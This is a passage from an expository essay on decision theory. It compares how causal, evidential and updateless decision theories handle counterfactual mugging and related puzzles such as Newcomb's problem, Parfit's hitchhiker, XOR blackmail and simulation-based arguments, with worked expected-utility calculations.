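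His argument doesn't show that you should pay Omega, either. Suppose Omega predicted that you would pay, so that you have had an even chance of winning $10,000. If you treat that risk as settled, you win $10,000 after heads whether you pay or refuse, but paying loses $100 after tails and refusing loses nothing. Refusing is therefore better, however you feel about risk, as long as you prefer more money to less. If Omega predicted that you would refuse, the prize after heads is zero either way, and refusing is again better. To justify paying, you would have to let the prize after heads vary with your choice, as UDT does.

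### A bet about an unknown past

Critics have also attacked CDT's treatment of the past, using cases where the agent does not know the relevant facts. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes Suzie, who must choose between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand.

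| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie believes that the distant past and the laws determine everything that happens, including her actions, but that she can still choose freely. If she takes Bet 1, P must be false, so she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P must be true, so she wins $1. The two $10 results cannot happen.

EDT therefore recommends Bet 2. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect the world as it was in 10 million BC. If c is its credence in P, then

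EU(Bet 1) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

EU(Bet 2) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10.

Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of c, so CDT recommends a bet that Suzie is certain to lose.

This calculation follows from David Lewis's influential account of counterfactuals. To work out what would have happened if Suzie had acted differently, you imagine a world that matches ours until just before the act. Then a small "miracle" occurs, such as a neuron firing in violation of our laws of nature, and she acts differently. The distant past is the same whichever bet you imagine her taking, so P has the same truth value in each case.

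The difficulty extends beyond Lewis's account. As *Decision-making under determinism* explains, you have no causal control over the past or the laws, so it seems you should hold both fixed. But under determinism, the two together entail what you will do, so you can't hold both fixed and still compare two acts.

Choosing policies would not by itself help Suzie, because she hasn't observed anything that she could decline to update on. An agent that compares policies causally would still hold P constant and take Bet 1. A UDT agent would presumably take Bet 2, because a past that leads its algorithm to return "Bet 2" is one in which P is true.

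### Elga's proof and Fusco's reply

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a different account of counterfactuals would not give CDT's defenders everything they want. He considers two decisions by someone who thinks a deterministic theory of nature, D, is probably true. In each, the person can raise a hand or keep it down.

In "Betting on the laws", the agent raises their hand to endorse D and keeps it down to deny D. They get 1 unit of utility for being right and 0 for being wrong. D is probably true and they can't influence it, so they should apparently raise their hand.

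In "Newcomb on the past", the agent gets a large benefit M if another proposition, H, is true, and also a small benefit T if they keep their hand down. H states that the condition of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that they raise their hand. Because H is about the past, CDT's defenders want to say that the agent should keep their hand down and gain T, just as they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

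Let P_up be the probabilities on the supposition that they raise their hand, and P_down the probabilities on the supposition that they keep it down. If they raise it and D is true, then H must be true as well. If they keep it down and H is true, then D must be false. And if keeping it down is better in "Newcomb on the past" however small T is compared with M, then supposing that they raise it cannot make H more probable. Putting these together gives

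P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D).

But endorsing D in "Betting on the laws" is better only if P_up(D) is greater than P_down(not D). So no theory that evaluates an act by its average utility, supposing you perform it, can give both answers. EDT avoids the difficulty because its supporters are happy to raise their hand in "Newcomb on the past".

The proof assumes that the agent starts from the same credences in both decisions. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the agent may have the same credences at first but different ones by the time it acts. When the agent sees which prizes are on offer, it may change its mind about what it will do, and so about what a good predictor has already predicted.

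Fusco illustrates this with a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the resident would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that they would go. If the resident is 75% sure of staying, CDT values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. But if they start to travel and become more than 40% sure that they will go, going has the higher expected utility.

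In Elga's problems, the laws of nature take the place of the predictor. In "Betting on the laws", the agent can become confident that it will raise its hand, and therefore that H is true. In "Newcomb on the past", it becomes confident that it will keep its hand down, and therefore that H is probably false. Elga's inequalities then apply to different credences, so they no longer contradict each other. If the agent faces both decisions at once, Fusco adds up the prizes and treats the result as a new problem. A CDT agent can then pursue the larger of the two prizes, either the one for betting correctly on D or the small one for keeping its hand down.

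This answers Elga's proof, but it doesn't change CDT's advice to Suzie. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever her credence in P, so it doesn't matter if that credence shifts as she deliberates. A defender of CDT has to accept Bet 1 for the same reason they accept the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

### What to hold fixed instead

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees with Ahmed that Suzie should take Bet 2, but he doesn't adopt EDT for every problem. He proposes a rule called Fixity, which requires that if you are certain of a fact and certain that your decision does not affect it, you remain certain of it whichever option you suppose you take.

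Suzie isn't certain whether P is true, but she is certain that the laws make P true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. She can't affect this connection, so Fixity requires her to hold it fixed when she considers each bet. She therefore loses $1 on the supposition that she takes Bet 1 and wins $1 on the supposition that she takes Bet 2.

The resulting theory combines EDT and CDT. To evaluate an option, you use EDT on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine what you do, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. You then average the two results, weighting each by the probability of its assumption given that the option is compatible with those facts. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following Kment's theory takes one box if it is certain that such facts determine its choice, and two if it is certain that they don't.

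In counterfactual mugging, the weights make no difference, because EDT and CDT both value paying at −$100 after tails.

CDT could also adopt a different account of what would have happened if you had acted differently. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Cian Dorr argues that under determinism the laws would have been the same, but history would have been very slightly different all the way back. With this account, CDT would recommend Bet 2, because P would be true if Suzie took Bet 2 and false if she took Bet 1.

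In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow (2021) gives a case in which Dorr's account makes CDT recommend the wrong bet. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in a particular state, c. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing if it didn't. Bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 if it didn't. You should obviously take Bet A. Suppose you are about to take it. On Dorr's account, if you had taken Bet B instead, the universe would have begun differently and you would have won $11. CDT therefore recommends Bet B, even though you know it will pay only $1.

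Gallow proposes that if you had chosen differently, neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different. To avoid a contradiction, he gives up the standard principle that if two things would both have been true, then anything they jointly entail would have been true as well. This lets CDT recommend Bet A, but it doesn't lead Suzie to take Bet 2, because P is about the distant past and would also have stayed the same.

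### Why the mugging is different

Suzie doesn't know whether P is true, and she couldn't find out while her choice remained open, because if she learned that P was true, she could infer that she would take Bet 2. In counterfactual mugging, however, you know that Omega's coin landed tails, and you can still either pay or refuse.

For the same reason, your choice is not evidence about the coin. Suzie's choice gives her new evidence about the past, which is why an EDT agent lets P vary between her options. In Gallow's bet on a known initial state, an EDT agent takes Bet A because it already knows how the universe began. You likewise already know how Omega's coin landed. A UDT agent would also take Bet A, since nothing it could win in another world depends on which bet it takes in this one.

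Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, defends what he calls the openness of the past. He thinks that when you decide, you should see yourself as choosing between whole worlds that differ in their pasts as well as their futures. Even if he is right, when Omega asks for the money, the coin has landed tails in every world you could choose between. A UDT agent also counts worlds in which the coin landed heads, and Suzie's bet gives no reason to do that.

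## Where the three theories agree and part across related problems

In counterfactual mugging, CDT and EDT give the same answer and UDT gives a different one. With small changes to the story, UDT agrees with EDT but not CDT in some related problems, and with CDT but not EDT in others.

All three theories recommend the same act in most everyday choices. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this happens whenever your act causes everything it is correlated with. If you can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill, and nobody has predicted your choice, all three normally recommend taking the $100. The theories start to disagree when somebody predicts what you will do and acts on the prediction.

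| Problem | What you know when you choose | CDT | EDT | UDT | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Nothing about the opaque box | Take both | Take one | Take one | CDT |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Both boxes are full | Take both | Take both | Take one | UDT |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | You are safely in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | UDT |
| XOR blackmail | You have received the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | EDT |
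| Yankees and Red Sox | Whether you will win your bet | Yankees | Red Sox | Yankees | EDT |
| High-or-low card game | Your card is low | Show it | Show it | Hide it | UDT |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | How the coin landed | Refuse | Pay, if its two responses are correlated | Pay | CDT |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | UDT |

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the first four problems using FDT, which gives the same answers as UDT in all of them.

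### Newcomb's problem with closed and open boxes

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent gets no new information before choosing, and only CDT recommends taking both boxes. If the prediction is 99% accurate, the expected payoff under both EDT and UDT is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two.

Now suppose both boxes are transparent. The small box contains $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicted that you would take only the large box on seeing both boxes full. You see that both are full. Under both CDT and EDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the large box is worth $1,000,000, so an agent following either theory takes both.

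UDT compares policies from a point before you looked. The predictor doesn't care what you would do on seeing an empty box, so in that case you may as well take the $1,000. With 99% accuracy,

EU(take one if full) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

EU(take both if full) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

UDT therefore leaves behind $1,000 that it can see.

UDT's answer changes if the predictor instead fills the large box exactly when it predicts that you would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one empty. UDT then takes both boxes when the large one is full. When the large box is empty, UDT takes only that box and gets nothing. This policy has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, compared with $11,000 for always taking both. CDT and EDT take both boxes in either version, whether the large box is full or empty.

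A perfect predictor would never show an empty box to an agent with this policy, but one that is 99% accurate would do so about once in a hundred games. The agent would then give up $1,000 and get nothing. Critics make this point with a case called Bomb, in which the agent dies because of a similar error by the predictor.

Of the three theories, only EDT recommends taking one box when the large box is opaque and both when it is transparent. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, counts this against it. He imagines Mary, who follows EDT and faces a 90% reliable predictor, with $10 and $1 in place of the usual sums. Before she sees inside the boxes, she values taking one at $9 and taking both at $2. But she knows that once she has seen the contents, she will value taking both at $1 more than taking one, whatever she sees. Arntzenius thinks that a rational person's preferences should not change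 predictably just because she has learned something. A CDT agent avoids this problem because it prefers both boxes throughout.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an EDT agent would pay to avoid seeing the contents, as in Schwarz's demon example. But they conclude that you should take one box in both versions, while Arntzenius concludes that you should take two in both. He calls people who would take only one of two full transparent boxes "insane" but accepts that they would end up richer than everyone else.

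### Parfit's hitchhiker

This problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you are dying in the desert when a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't make you pay once you are there, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. She believed your promise, and you are now in the city.

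CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once they have been rescued, because paying can neither cause the rescue nor give them new evidence about it. But an agent who can foresee this refusal can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves such agents in the desert.

UDT compares the two policies from a point before the driver decides:

EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

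EU(refuse) = 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000.

Paying is better by $979,010, the same advantage that taking one box has in the first transparent-box problem. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two problems as equivalent. Being in the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and the driver's $1,000 corresponds to the money in the small box.

Some philosophers nevertheless think that you should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because death in the desert is the most vivid part of one story and the abandoned $1,000 is the most vivid part of the other. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. If that is why you would pay, your intuition supports keeping promises but does little to support UDT. A better test would replace the driver with a machine to which you owed nothing.

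### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised this problem to show how someone could exploit an EDT agent. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

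- You have no termites, and you will pay on receiving the letter.
- You have termites, and you will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".) You have received it.

| Your policy | If you have termites | If you have no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 |
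| Refuse on receiving the letter | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing |

An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, it has no termites and loses only $1,000, and if it refuses, it has termites and loses $1,000,000. It therefore pays, while a CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether it has termites.

UDT also refuses. If t is the prior probability of termites, then

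EU(pay) = −1,000,000t − 1,000(1 − t)

EU(refuse) = −1,000,000t.

Refusing is better by 1,000(1 − t) dollars. It does not protect the house, but it saves $1,000 whenever there are no termites.

CDT and FDT agree here, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents following the two theories imagine the alternative differently. Suppose an agent has termites, gets the letter and refuses to pay. A CDT agent will say that if it had paid, it would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. That would require the perfect predictor to have made a mistake. An FDT agent will say that the letter would never have come.

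EDT goes wrong because it updates on the letter. Before the letter arrives, being the kind of agent who pays is no evidence about termites, so an updateless EDT agent would refuse. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, better self-knowledge doesn't help an ordinary EDT agent, because it pays even if it knows it is going to pay.

In more ordinary blackmail, such as the researcher's threat to release a virus, CDT and EDT agents both pay. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar threat, in which paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. A UDT agent refuses, because a blackmailer who can predict a refusal rarely makes the threat. If the blackmailer always recognises payers but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e, refusing costs 1,000,000e dollars on average and paying costs $1,000. A UDT agent therefore refuses if e is below 0.1%, even when it has the blackmail letter and knows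 that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

EDT also disagrees with the other two theories about a series of baseball bets that Arntzenius describes. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, you must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Win $1 | Lose $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Lose $1 | Win $2 |

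Just before you choose, a perfect predictor of both your choices and the games tells you whether you will win your bet.

If an EDT agent hears that it will win, it expects to gain $1 by betting on the Yankees or $2 by betting on the Red Sox. If it hears that it will lose, it expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time. Over ten games, it expects to lose $1 nine times and win $2 once, for a net loss of $7.

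Arntzenius's CDT agent pays attention to which team will win, because its bet can't affect that:

EU(bet on the Yankees) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70

EU(bet on the Red Sox) = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.70.

It always bets on the Yankees, and over ten games it expects to be up $7.

This calculation assumes that the announcement leaves the agent's credence in a Yankees win at 90%. In a footnote, Arntzenius says he is supposing that the agent has no credences about which bet it will make. An agent who thought the two bets equally likely would get the same result. But if a CDT agent is certain that it will bet on the Yankees and then hears that it will lose, it can infer that the Red Sox will win, so it now prefers to bet on them. If it becomes confident that it will switch, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win, which gives it a reason to switch back. By Bayes' theorem, this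 instability arises when the agent starts out more than about 82% confident that it will bet on the Yankees, so the $7 gain depends on the agent being less confident than that.

UDT's answer depends on which announcements the predictor could truthfully make to someone with each policy. Chris Leong discusses this constraint in *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*.

| Policy | If the Yankees win | If the Red Sox win | Average |
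|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet on the Yankees | "You will win", +$1 | "You will lose", −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Always bet on the Red Sox | "You will lose", −$1 | "You will win", +$2 | −$0.70 |
| Yankees if told "win", Red Sox if told "lose" | Either announcement would be true | Neither announcement would be true | Not possible in every game |
| Red Sox if told "win", Yankees if told "lose" | Neither announcement would be true | Either announcement would be true | Not possible in every game |

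In this problem, a true announcement is made before every game, which rules out the last two policies. UDT chooses the better of the other two, which is to always bet on the Yankees.

In Leong's explanation of EDT's mistake, the announcement only has to be true of the bet you actually make. If you hear "you will win" and would bet on the Yankees, the predictor has told the truth as long as the Yankees win. The announcement doesn't imply that you would also have won by betting on the Red Sox.

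CDT agents get richer in this example, and Arntzenius uses it to answer people who defend EDT on the grounds that one-boxers get richer in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed replies that we should judge a theory by what its followers can foresee from their evidence when they choose, and someone who has heard that they will win their bet can foresee winning $2 by betting on the Red Sox. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz objects that this standard amounts to assuming EDT.

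Schwarz thinks comparing winnings is informative only if the agents face the same choice, and that each side defines "the same choice" differently. Ahmed groups agents by what they know. Schwarz groups them by the facts they can't control, so he doesn't compare someone whose opaque box is full with someone whose box is empty. Supporters of FDT compare people who see a full transparent box with people who see an empty one. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his grouping without assuming what he wants to prove, and says the others can't justify theirs without doing the same. The $7 gain and the $7 loss are therefore correct, but they count against EDT only if we should compare agents over the whole series of games.

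### The high-or-low card game

*Embedded Agency* gives exact stakes for the game in which Alice may show her card to Bob, who can predict her policy. The card is equally likely to be high or low, and Alice and Bob play only once. Bob states his credence p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating his true credence.

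Alice has drawn a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, she loses money unless Bob is already certain that it is low. CDT and EDT therefore recommend showing it.

UDT compares her policies before the draw. If she always hides her card, Bob's credence stays at 0.5 and she loses 0.5² = $0.25 whichever card she has. If she shows only low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing with a low card and $1 with a high one, an average of $0.50. So UDT recommends hiding the low card.

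Showing low cards only occasionally doesn't help. If Alice shows a low card with probability r, Bob's credence that a hidden card is high is 1/(2 − r), and her average loss is

1 / (2(2 − r)).

This rises from $0.25 when r is 0 to $0.50 when r is 1.

Secrecy is valuable to Alice because her loss is squared. Bob's credence averages 0.5 over the two cards whatever her policy is, so if she lost p dollars instead of p², hiding every card and showing low ones would both cost her $0.50 on average. With the squared loss, she loses $1 when Bob is certain her card is high, but only $0.25 when his credence is 0.5.

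The amounts show why the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Hiding a low card costs Alice 25 cents, just as paying Omega costs you $100. In return, she would have lost 75 cents less if the card had been high. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, prefers it to the original because Omega seems to be trying to trick you. In the card game, Alice creates the problem herself by wanting to keep a secret.

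### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently proposed a symmetric version of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid after the other result.

| Your policy | Gain if heads | Gain if tails |
|---|---|---|
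| Pay after either result | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse after either result | $0 | $0 |

These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma between the person you would be after heads and the person you would be after tails. UDT chooses to pay after either result, which nets $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. A CDT agent reasons that Omega has already made its prediction, so refusing saves $100. The agent therefore refuses after either result and gets nothing.

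According to the wiki entry, supporters of the example take it to show that you should consider branches you know aren't real. The argument is stronger than in the original problem because an agent who ignores the other branch does worse whichever way the coin lands.

However, an updateful EDT agent may also pay. Suppose the coin has landed heads. The agent wants to know whether Omega predicted that it would pay after tails. If it reasons in the same way about both results, paying now is evidence that it would also have paid then. Let c be the amount by which paying raises its credence that Omega made that prediction. Paying is better if

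10,000c > 100,

which means that c need only exceed one percentage point. The agent doesn't have to care about what happens in an unreal branch. It knows that the coin landed heads, and it wants the $10,000 that it may receive in the actual world. Its reasoning is the same as in Newcomb's problem.

One reply is to make the problem less symmetric by having Omega ask for $100 after heads but $200 after tails. Because the requests now differ, an agent that always responds to identical requests in the same way can't as easily infer that it would pay both. UDT still pays after either result, netting $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails.

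This change does little to separate EDT from UDT. An EDT agent asked for $200 pays if c is greater than two percentage points. Someone who would pay $100 for a likely $10,000 would probably pay $200 as well, so the two responses should still be strongly correlated. EDT would refuse only if the agent's two responses were almost independent, or if the agent already knew what it would have done after the other result, because paying would then give it almost no evidence about Omega's prediction.

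Leong's later version, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaces the prize with a threat. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have done after the other result, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the setup and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope, and if it predicted that you would have refused, it does $1,000,000 worth of damage to you. A CDT agent still refuses, because its choice can't change the sealed prediction. An EDT agent pays if paying raises its credence in a favourable prediction by more than one in a million.

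One commenter said he would refuse because the person Omega might punish did not exist. This misreads the problem, because the damage happens in the real branch even though the prediction is about an unreal one. Another commenter noted that the new version involves extortion and that paying might encourage more. Leong answered that we should assume nobody will ever find out and Omega will never do anything similar again.

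Both versions show that what you would have done in an unreal branch can matter to what happens in the real one, but neither shows that you should pay in counterfactual mugging. You can accept that unreal branches can matter in this way and still refuse to give up $100 when, as in Nesov's problem, nothing else in the real branch depends on whether you pay.

### Who benefits from an updateless policy

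In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes two kinds of problem. In "all-upside" cases, the agent who follows the updateless policy also benefits from it. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out what the predictor has predicted, but still does better by choosing as if it couldn't. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the agent makes a sacrifice that benefits only a version of itself in another branch, one it no longer believes is real.

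The wiki entry places Parfit's hitchhiker in the first group, even though someone already in the city loses $1,000 by paying. A commenter on Demski's post suggests this is because you would never have reached the city if you would refuse to pay a perfectly accurate driver. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks you for $100 after tails whether you would pay or refuse. Demski agrees, and adds that the updateless policy is a definite improvement in all-upside cases but a gamble in mixed-upside ones.

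We can check this by comparing UDT's policy with the main alternative in each problem, separately for each possible state of the facts you can't control. The figures assume perfect predictors.

| Problem | UDT's policy and its rival | Advantage of UDT's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, either version | Take one, not both | $999,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay, not refuse | $999,000 |
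| XOR blackmail | Refuse, not pay | $0 with termites, $1,000 without |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Always pay, not always refuse | $9,900 after heads, $9,900 after tails |
| Yankees and Red Sox | Yankees, not Red Sox | $2 if the Yankees win, −$4 if the Red Sox win |
| High-or-low card game | Hide a low card, not show it | −$0.25 with a low card, $0.75 with a high one |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay, not refuse | −$100 after tails, $10,000 after heads |

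In the first four rows, UDT's policy never does worse, so its advantage doesn't depend on how likely you think each possibility is. In the last three, it does worse in one branch and better in another. Betting on the Yankees is worthwhile only if their chance of winning is above two thirds, and paying Omega only if the prior probability of heads is above 1/101. But in the card game, if Alice and Bob both start with credence h that the card is high, always hiding it costs h² on average and showing low cards costs h, so hiding is better for every h between 0 and 1.

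The division is less clear when predictors make mistakes. If the driver in Parfit's problem misjudges one person in a hundred, she will leave some honest travellers to die and give some dishonest ones a free ride. Paying is still much better on average, but no longer in every case.

Demski notes that one can construct decision theories that follow the updateless policy in all-upside cases but not in mixed-upside ones. An agent following such a theory could pay the driver and leave the $1,000 in the small transparent box, but keep its $100 when Omega's coin landed tails. Demski thinks a natural theory is unlikely to do the reverse.

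## When the agent may be the predictor's simulation

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay Omega because they are certain that the coin landed tails. If Omega makes its prediction by running a conscious copy of the agent, that certainty may be unjustified, because the agent might be the copy. Both theories can then recommend paying.

Suppose that after heads, Omega scans your brain and runs a copy of you on a computer. Omega tells the copy that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. If the copy agrees, Omega gives the real you $10,000. After tails, Omega runs no copy and asks you for the money. The copy has your memories and hears the same words you would, so someone who hears "tails" can't tell whether they are the real person after tails or the copy after heads.

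If you give each possibility a credence of 0.5, CDT values paying at

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and refusing at $0. A CDT agent can count the $10,000 because the copy's answer causes Omega to hand it over. EDT gives the same figures. The result equals the one Nesov calculated from before the toss, but here the agent has updated on everything it has heard, and 0.5 is its current credence that it is the copy. Even a small credence would do. Paying is worthwhile whenever your credence that you are the copy is above 1/101, the same threshold that UDT applies to the prior probability of heads.

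Neal made an early version of this argument about Newcomb's problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer quantify it in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). If a CDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation, it expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 by taking one box instead of two.

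The argument fits Newcomb's problem better than counterfactual mugging, where Omega has to tell the copy something false. Nesov's Omega is completely honest. If you were sure that it would never deceive even a copy, hearing "tails" would prove that you were not one. Replying that Omega is only doing a calculation, and so isn't telling anyone anything, would undermine the argument, which needs the copy to be someone you might be.

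### How Omega makes its prediction

The argument works only if Omega's prediction method creates someone with experiences like yours. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, thinks a reliable predictor would have to do this. You could base your choice on anything, such as the number of letters in a childhood friend's name, so a predictor that was always right would need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you.

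In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) agrees that nearly perfect prediction of human choices requires simulating people's thoughts, and adds that the simulation would be conscious if functionalism is true (that is, if anything that works the same way as a conscious mind is also conscious). But he also describes predictors that create no copies and use only statistical patterns in people's histories and examination results. These predictors are still accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. According to Neal, CDT rightly recommends one box when the predictor simulates you and two when it relies on statistics.

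In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent pays even if Omega is right only slightly more than half the time, so Omega can use statistics instead of a simulation. Suppose Omega uses a questionnaire about how agents make decisions, and predicts both payers and refusers with 80% accuracy. A UDT agent pays if its answers depend on its policy. A CDT or EDT agent who knows that Omega uses a questionnaire knows that it is not itself a simulated copy, so it refuses, as in the standard case.

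Omega could predict perfectly without running a copy of you. For example, if you were a computer program, it might prove from your source code that you would pay.

Cooper and colleagues consider whether you should identify with the prediction even then. Perhaps only behavior makes something "you", in which case a prediction that always matches your choice would count. They develop this idea for agents whose choices depend on one another in complicated ways. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice and doesn't remember her first choice when making the second. Given how closely the twins' choices are related, Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as a majority vote among three simulations of Dorothea, with Theodora following the vote five times out of six. The two choices involve six simulations in total, and there is one real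 Dorothea, so her credence that she is the real one is only 1/7.

With credences of this kind, CDT can recommend the policy that is best beforehand. But Dorothea has to think that she is probably part of a simulation that, as far as she knows, nobody is running. Cooper and colleagues also show that if a tiny change in your probability of choosing an act can cause a sudden jump in how others respond, no reasonable credences about who you are will always make this method work.

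### Whether the copy cares about the original

A simulated copy of the agent can't spend the $10,000. If it cares only about its own future, it has no reason to earn the money for someone else. In his 2006 version of the argument, Neal therefore supposes that the simulated person sympathizes with the real one, or that both had planned to give the money to charity.

Let k be how much you would care, if you were the copy, about a dollar going to the original, compared with how much you care about your own dollars if you are real. With equal credence in being each of them, paying is worth

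0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000k = 5,000k − 50.

You should pay if k is greater than 0.01. If k is zero, paying has an expected value of −$50, so you should refuse. The threshold is the same as the one for caring about an unrealised branch, but this kind of concern is easier to defend because, if you are the copy, the coin did land heads and the person who gets the money exists.

Whether caring about yourself includes caring about anyone with your memories and character depends on your view of personal identity. Someone who thinks that identity requires physical continuity would say it doesn't, just as they would object to being killed and replaced by a perfect simulation. Armstrong (2011) developed a decision theory for such cases, in which the right decision depends on how far copies care about one another. A selfish person who expected Omega to copy them would have good reason to become less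 selfish beforehand, since they would want any copy to earn them the $10,000.

### Credences about which observer you are

In the example above, exactly one person hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands, so a credence of 0.5 in being the copy seems natural. The right credence is less clear if Omega always runs the copy before the toss, when it doesn't yet know whether it will need the prediction. The copy then hears "tails" in either case, and the real person hears it too if the coin lands tails.

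This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. When she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is or remember having woken before. "Halfers" think her credence in heads should be 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once however the coin landed. "Thirders" think it should be 1/3, because only a third of the awakenings in a long series of experiments would follow heads.

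For a thirder who hears "tails" from Omega, there are three equally likely possibilities: being the copy before heads, the copy before tails, or the real person after tails. Let X be the prize. Paying earns X in the first case, has no effect in the second and costs $100 in the third. A CDT thirder therefore values paying at

(1/3) × X − (1/3) × 100,

and pays when X is more than $100. A CDT halfer gives the three possibilities credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so they value paying at X/2 − 25 dollars and pay for any prize above $50.

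An EDT agent also treats its answer as evidence of what the other person who hears "tails" will do. If the coin lands tails, it associates paying with a $100 loss, whether it is the copy or the original. An EDT halfer therefore values paying at X/2 − 50 dollars, and an EDT thirder at X/3 − 200/3 dollars.

| Agent | Pays if the prize is more than |
|---|---|
| UDT | $100 |
| CDT thirder | $100 |
| CDT halfer | $50 |
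| EDT halfer | $100 |
| EDT thirder | $200 |

With Nesov's $10,000 prize, they all pay. With a $75 prize, the CDT halfer pays even though the policy of paying loses money on average. With a $150 prize, the EDT thirder refuses to pay even though the policy would make money on average. The other two updating agents make the same choice as UDT at every prize.

The CDT thirder's success here is an instance of a result in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2017). If a game is additive, meaning that each decision adds its own amount to the total payout, a CDT thirder always maximises the expected payout calculated beforehand, while a CDT halfer sometimes fails to.

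In other games, a CDT thirder can go wrong. Suppose that Omega asks for $101 after tails. After heads, it runs two copies and gives the original $100 only if both agree to pay. The policy of paying loses 50 cents on average, so UDT refuses. A CDT thirder has a credence of 2/3 in being one of the copies. If it expects the other copy to pay, paying is worth

(2/3) × 100 − (1/3) × 101 = $33,

so it pays. If it expects the other copy to refuse, paying can't earn the prize, so it refuses. Either expectation confirms itself, and CDT has no rule for choosing the better one.

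Philosophers still disagree about the credences themselves. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position. A standard objection is that a bookmaker can guarantee that a halfer who follows CDT loses money, but the paper argues that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty to use.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

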